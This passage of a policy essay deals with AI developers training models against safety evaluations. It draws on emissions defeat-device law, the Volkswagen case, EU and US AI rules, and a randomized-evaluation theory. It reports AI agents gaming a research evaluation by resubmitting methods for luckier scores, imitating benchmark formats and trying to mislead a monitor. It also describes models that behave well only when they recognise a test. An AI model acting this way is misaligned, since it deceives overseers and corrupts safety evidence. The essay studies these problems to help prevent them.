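| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
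| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came between the bottom and middle methods. For deception, the top method was no better than the middle one, within the margin of error. We would expect this if the last gains in score were mostly inflation, but Chen and colleagues point out that such small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. They also note that steady returns can look flat on this kind of scale. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to decide between these explanations.

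The same caution applies to the comparison with people. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a score. The automated researchers' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, which biases it upwards, as the paper acknowledges.

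The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three in its ranking, and it repeated a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The researchers warn that agents more determined to avoid detection could do more damage.

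### When the final test becomes the target

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That version's training data contained only about 2,400 examples.

Here the agent was optimising for Petri itself, so the audit was no longer an independent final test. The 65% shows that a small amount of data can produce a large gain on this audit, but it is weaker evidence that the model was nearly as safe as the released one. Chen and colleagues caution that their finding does not apply directly to alignment as a whole.

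Selecting for one score can also push a model to the limit of other checks. In another experiment, agents spent a week optimising a 32-billion-parameter model for Petri, and the evaluator rejected versions that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The highest-scoring version closed much more of the safety gap than the eventual winner but failed this check. The winner only just passed, because the lower end of its estimated refusal rating was exactly at the limit. With 340 versions scored, one can pass such a check partly by luck, so the developer should measure the winner's refusals again on new requests.

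For all these faults, a test could at least roughly distinguish good behaviour from bad, but some alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on questions that are hard to check could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. A held-back test would not catch these errors if it contained them too.

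### A decision procedure

The choice between training on a test and holding it back depends on whether the failures are harmful in themselves and on how easily the developer could replace the test. An automated search can generate new jailbreaks fairly easily. A realistic scenario that a model doesn't recognise as a test is much harder to build, and a developer may have only a few.

1. Before training, divide the tests into three groups: some to train on, some for comparing versions, and at least one for the final check. Tests with similar questions or the same blind spots belong in the same group.
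2. When a model fails, ask whether the failure could do harm in the form in which it appeared. If so, train on it, and stop using that test as evidence of wider safety.
3. If the failure is only a sign of a wider problem, look for the cause and change the training, for example by teaching the principle that the model broke.
4. Compare the new versions on the second group of tests, and keep a count of how many there were.
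5. Run the final test once the version for release is fixed. If it fails and the result guides another round of training, move that test to the second group and find a new one for the final check.

The table applies this to the three types of test.

| Type of test | If the test is easy to replace | If the test is hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard test | Train on the successful attacks, then search for new ones against the retrained model | Still fix any attack that outsiders could use, and pay for a new test before claiming wider resistance |
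| Capability test | Don't train the model to score lower. Replace questions that have leaked | Keep the questions private, and use them only on models tested at full strength |
| Behavioural test | Use some scenes to find causes and compare methods, then build new ones for the final check | Keep it for the release decision, and don't train on its scenes or choose training data by its score |

Scarce tests should usually be held back from training, but safeguard tests are an exception, because leaving a known attack open to preserve a measurement would expose people to harm. Raising a capability score doesn't protect anyone by itself, so it doesn't make up for the evidence lost by training on the test.

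Ordinary use is one source of replacement behavioural tests. A developer with permission to study its users' conversations can train on problems found in one month and test on a random sample from the next. This works only for faults common enough to appear in the sample. For rare and serious misconduct, such as sabotage, the developer depends on staged scenarios. If only one good set of scenarios is left, the developer should save it for a model it would otherwise be ready to release.

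## Writing the distinction into rules

A developer can hold tests back voluntarily, but a regulator needs a rule that also binds developers who don't want to. Such a rule is hard to draft because banning all training on material that resembles a test would stop developers from training models to resist the jailbreaks in circulation. But if the rule allowed all such training, a developer could teach a model to fail a bioweapons test and report the low score as evidence of safety.

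The clearest legal precedent comes from vehicle emissions. Carmakers design engines with official tests in mind, so the law has to distinguish an engine that has become cleaner on the road from one that is clean only in the laboratory.

### The ban on defeat devices

US and EU law both prohibit defeat devices, which are parts or software that weaken a vehicle's emission controls outside the test. The US definition for heavy-duty vehicles, in the eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, covers any device that makes the controls less effective in conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". It has four exceptions:

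- the official test substantially includes those conditions
- the vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident
- the device does no more than starting the engine requires
- the device keeps an emergency vehicle from losing power.

When the regulator investigated a car design, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required the manufacturer to show that the design did not "unnecessarily" make the emission controls less effective in normal driving than in the test.

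The EU definition covers any design element that senses temperature, speed or another parameter in order to adjust the emission controls and makes them less effective in normal use. The EU has no exception for emergency vehicles, and its exception for engine protection applies only if the device is also necessary for safe driving.

The ban exempts conditions that the test covers because the result isn't misleading in those cases. If the controls weaken in those conditions, the extra pollution shows up in the result.

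### The Volkswagen case

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on five routes in California. They compared the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions, which harm health, with the federal standard. Two of the cars also went through the official laboratory test.

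| Car | Emissions on the road | Emissions in the laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the standard | About half the standard |
| B | 5 to 20 times the standard | A little over a third of the standard |
| C | At or below the standard, except for about 10 times the standard on a hilly route | No result reported |

Cold starts can't explain the gap, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less. Emissions also depended heavily on the route. Car B averaged six times the standard on a long highway drive between California and Washington State, but met the standard on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A road test on only those stretches would have missed the problem.

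WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. When regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The cars' software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the regulator's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

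According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the case covered about 590,000 vehicles, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

### A device that does not detect the test

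Software can be a defeat device even if it never recognises a test. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the buyer of a Volkswagen van complained about an update that Volkswagen had installed in 2017. After the update, the exhaust controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The seller argued that "normal use" meant the conditions of the laboratory test. It also said that every maker of diesel vehicles in that emissions category used a similar temperature range, and that the German authority had accepted it.

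The court held that normal use means real driving in the EU, where colder weather and higher roads are common, so the software was a defeat device. Preventing parts from clogging or ageing did not justify it, and neither would the cost of a better design. A manufacturer can use such a device only if no other technical solution would avoid an immediate danger to people in the vehicle or on the road. Even then, the device is not allowed if it would operate for most of the year in normal driving.

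Both definitions depend on whether the controls work less well in normal use than in the test, and neither requires proof that anyone meant to deceive. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test resembles Volkswagen's original software. A model that refuses harmful requests only when they come as single English messages resembles the later temperature range, because it doesn't detect the test but its protection covers the test conditions and little else.

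### Where the comparison with AI fails

The car-law definition of a defeat device fits capability tests badly. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may refuse them as reliably in ordinary chats as in the test, so it would have no defeat device under that definition. But the test was meant to measure what someone could do after getting past the refusals. A rule for AI therefore has to count jailbreaking, fine-tuning and theft of the weights as expected conditions wherever someone is likely to try them.

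AI safeguards also face attackers who keep trying prompts until one works, whereas drivers don't search for the altitude at which their cars pollute most.

Inspectors can measure nitrogen oxides in the same units on the road and in the laboratory. No instrument measures the risk from an AI model, so an assessor who suspects that a score is inflated can only run more tests, and those scores may be inflated too.

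Finally, investigators could ask who wrote Volkswagen's second set of engine settings. In an AI model, the equivalent may be a pattern that nobody created on purpose, spread across billions of weights. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare AI systems with the Volkswagen case but add examples in which no person planned the deception. In one, researchers evolved simulated organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by measuring the replication rate in special test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during the tests.

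### Current AI rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers an optional way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign the safety and security chapter must carry out a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before putting a model on the market.

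The strictest provisions on this subject concern elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that minimise both underperformance and deception by the model, and that match the abilities of people likely to misuse it. Fine-tuning is one of the listed methods. A developer who trained a model to refuse test questions and reported the resulting score as its capability would struggle to meet this standard.

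Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators and give them access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They are exempt if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if the model is about as safe as one already assessed. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that this comparison depends partly on benchmark performance. If so, a developer who suppressed a model's scores on dangerous capabilities could avoid the outside evaluation most likely to discover the suppression.

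The Code's commitments on safety frameworks and on identifying risks don't address whether developers may train against their evaluations. Its measure on gathering background information mentions reviews of training data, but its example is a search for poisoning or tampering. Under a recital, readers should interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A regulator could use this to argue that an inflated score doesn't count as an assessment, though an explicit rule would be a stronger basis.

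The UK's AI Security Institute publishes guidance but does not make law. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. The institute sees one benefit of outside testing as letting developers strengthen their safeguards against the specific attacks it reports. It therefore encourages one kind of training on test results, though it then needs new attacks for the next test. For capabilities, the institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

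California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as enacted in 2025, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no provision on training against tests. A developer who trained a model to fail a bioweapons test would not break this law by the training alone, but could break it by citing the score as proof that the model was harmless.

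MLCommons, an industry consortium, relies on the design of its chatbot safety benchmark, AILuminate, which has public practice prompts and hidden official ones. Developers can't train directly on the hidden prompts. But if both sets cover the same topics in the same format, the official score, like the parallel form in the 1991 school study, can't show whether the training works on other kinds of prompts.

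### Rules by intent, method or result

A regulator could prohibit training that aims to mislead (a rule by intent), training on test items or close copies (a rule by method), or reliance on scores that don't hold up on untrained variants (a rule by result). They give different answers in ordinary cases:

| What the developer did | Rule by intent | Rule by method | Rule by result |
|---|---|---|---|
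| Trained on a public jailbreak test and claimed only that the model resists those attacks | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Trained a model to get bioweapons questions wrong and reported low ability | Forbids it if the regulator can prove the aim | Forbids it | Forbids it if other questions or retraining reveal the ability |
| Filtered dangerous biology out of the training data | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it if the knowledge is hard to recover |
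| Reported the best score from 150 nearly identical versions | Usually allows it | Allows it | Forbids it if a fresh test gives a worse score |
| Trained on ordinary tasks and got a model that recognises tests | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids reliance on the score if the model doesn't recognise the variants |

A rule based on intent matches ordinary ideas of blame. It protects a developer who inflates a score by honest mistake, and it can justify severe penalties for one who does it knowingly. But regulators rarely have proof of what a team intended, and an honest mistake misleads the public as much as fraud does. The rule also rewards ignorance, because a developer who never checks whether a gain on the test transfers beyond it can truthfully deny knowing that it didn't.

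A rule based on training method is the easiest to follow. Engineers know in advance what they may not do, and an auditor can search the training data for test prompts. However, the rule would leave users exposed to known jailbreaks that appear in a test. It would also miss the kind of score inflation that AI agents produced in Anthropic's experiment without seeing any test questions. A developer could evade the rule by having a language model rewrite the test. If a regulator extended the ban to anything similar, the ban would soon cover ordinary safety training.

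A rule by result applies to the protection itself and, like emissions law, lets developers choose their methods. Its difficulties are practical. Someone has to write the variants, keep them secret and replace them. Verdicts based on small samples are unreliable, and developers can't be certain in advance that they will pass. If the rule required a high transferred share for every gain, it would also penalise a developer for fixing one dangerous jailbreak.

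The last problem disappears if the rule governs how developers use a score rather than how they train. It might read: "A developer may not rely on a test result as evidence of a safety property that is materially weaker in conditions the developer should reasonably expect." A developer could still train on any attack, as long as it claimed resistance only to that attack. "Rely on" would cover internal decisions as well as public statements, so a developer could not use a suppressed capability score to justify weaker protections.

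The other two approaches would still have a role. Training records would help investigators explain a gap, and intent would affect the penalty. Emissions regulators combine evidence in a similar way. The eCFR allows the EPA to test vehicles in driving conditions outside the official procedure. The manufacturer of a suspect design then has to show that its controls also work in those conditions or that an exception applies. Similarly, a gap in an AI system's results would start an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, and the developer could try to show that the variants were harder than the original test.

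### Randomly chosen tests as a repeated game

A rule by result needs tests that developers can't predict. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from Stanford and Harvard, study how such tests affect what developers train for. In their model, an evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer trains a model to get the best score it can, and the evaluator then draws the tasks. The evaluator wants the model to do well on everything that matters to society:

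value to society = sum over all tasks of (importance of the task × performance on it)

Neither the evaluator nor the developer knows every task, and the developer may know of some that the evaluator doesn't. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator commits to a fixed, published set that leaves tasks out, no scoring rule can guarantee the best model for society, because the developer has no reason to work on the missing tasks. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret pool, the developer does best by improving the model's average performance across all the tasks the developer thinks might come up.

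Suppose five families of jailbreak are equally common in real use. With the same effort, a developer can train its model narrowly, to resist every attack from two families, or broadly, to resist 60% of attacks from each of the five. If the evaluator announces which two families it will test, narrow training on those two scores 100% and broad training scores 60%, though narrow training stops only 40% of real attacks. If the evaluator instead draws one family at random and the developer thinks any of the five could come up, narrow training has an expected score of 40% and broad training 60%. The developer then prefers broad training, which also protects people better.

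This works even if the evaluator has tests for only two of the families, as long as the developer doesn't know that. But the developer learns from each round. After ten draws from the same two families, it can be fairly sure that the pool contains no others, and it will return to narrow training. If all five were in the pool, the chance of drawing only those two would be about 1 in 9,500.

Truong and colleagues put an upper limit on the loss. Assuming that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter, the shortfall from the best achievable value to society after t rounds is at most

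4B × kt ÷ (kt + N)

where k is the number of tasks revealed per round, N is the number of tasks that exist, and B is the largest possible difference in performance between two models on one task. With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the fraction is 9% after ten rounds and 50% after 100. The shortfall can never exceed B anyway, so the formula is informative only until the developer has seen about 133 of the 400 tasks.

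The evaluator can slow the leak by revealing fewer tasks, but this makes the scores noisier. Their variance is roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of scores between tasks. A more lasting remedy is to keep finding and filling gaps in the pool, using incident reports or audits. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, and an evaluator that at first knew of only four of the eight skills involved. Without corrections, the shortfall kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator made corrections, the shortfall rose at first and then declined. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which the researchers consider the default for many benchmarks.

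The theory covers only part of the problem of gaming. It assumes that a better score on a task reflects real improvement at that task, so it covers a developer who neglects untested dangers but not one who suppresses a capability or whose model recognises tests. It also requires the developer to believe that a danger might appear in the test. In practice, updating the tests is slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. They acknowledge that private tests are harder for the public to audit.

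### What developers would have to disclose

Emissions law also offers a precedent for disclosure. The US rules reproduced by FindLaw let the regulator ask a carmaker for the calibrations, software algorithms and design strategies that a car uses both during the test and outside it. The equivalent for an AI model starts with the training data that resembles the test. The developer should say where this data came from, how closely it matches the test's topics and format, and whether anyone chose it because it raised the score.

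The developer should also disclose how many versions it tested, how many times it ran each one, and how many failed before one passed, so that an assessor can account for luck.

For each kind of untrained variant, the developer should report the scores before and after training, the number of cases, and who wrote them. For safeguard tests, the report should also give the refusal rate on harmless requests.

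A developer should report capability results from a model with its safeguards off, along with how often that model still refused and how much effort testers put into eliciting its abilities. If the developer also publishes results with safeguards on, it should label them as evidence about the safeguards.

Test settings matter as well. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says it was running a coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators were not, which it discovered by reading transcripts they had posted. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, so that outsiders can check the work while the remaining tasks stay secret.

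Publishing everything would sometimes do harm, because attackers can use a working jailbreak and a honeypot soon stops working as a test once it is published. Developers could publish the scores, the number of attempts and a summary of the training data, and show the prompts and full transcripts only to evaluators bound by confidentiality.
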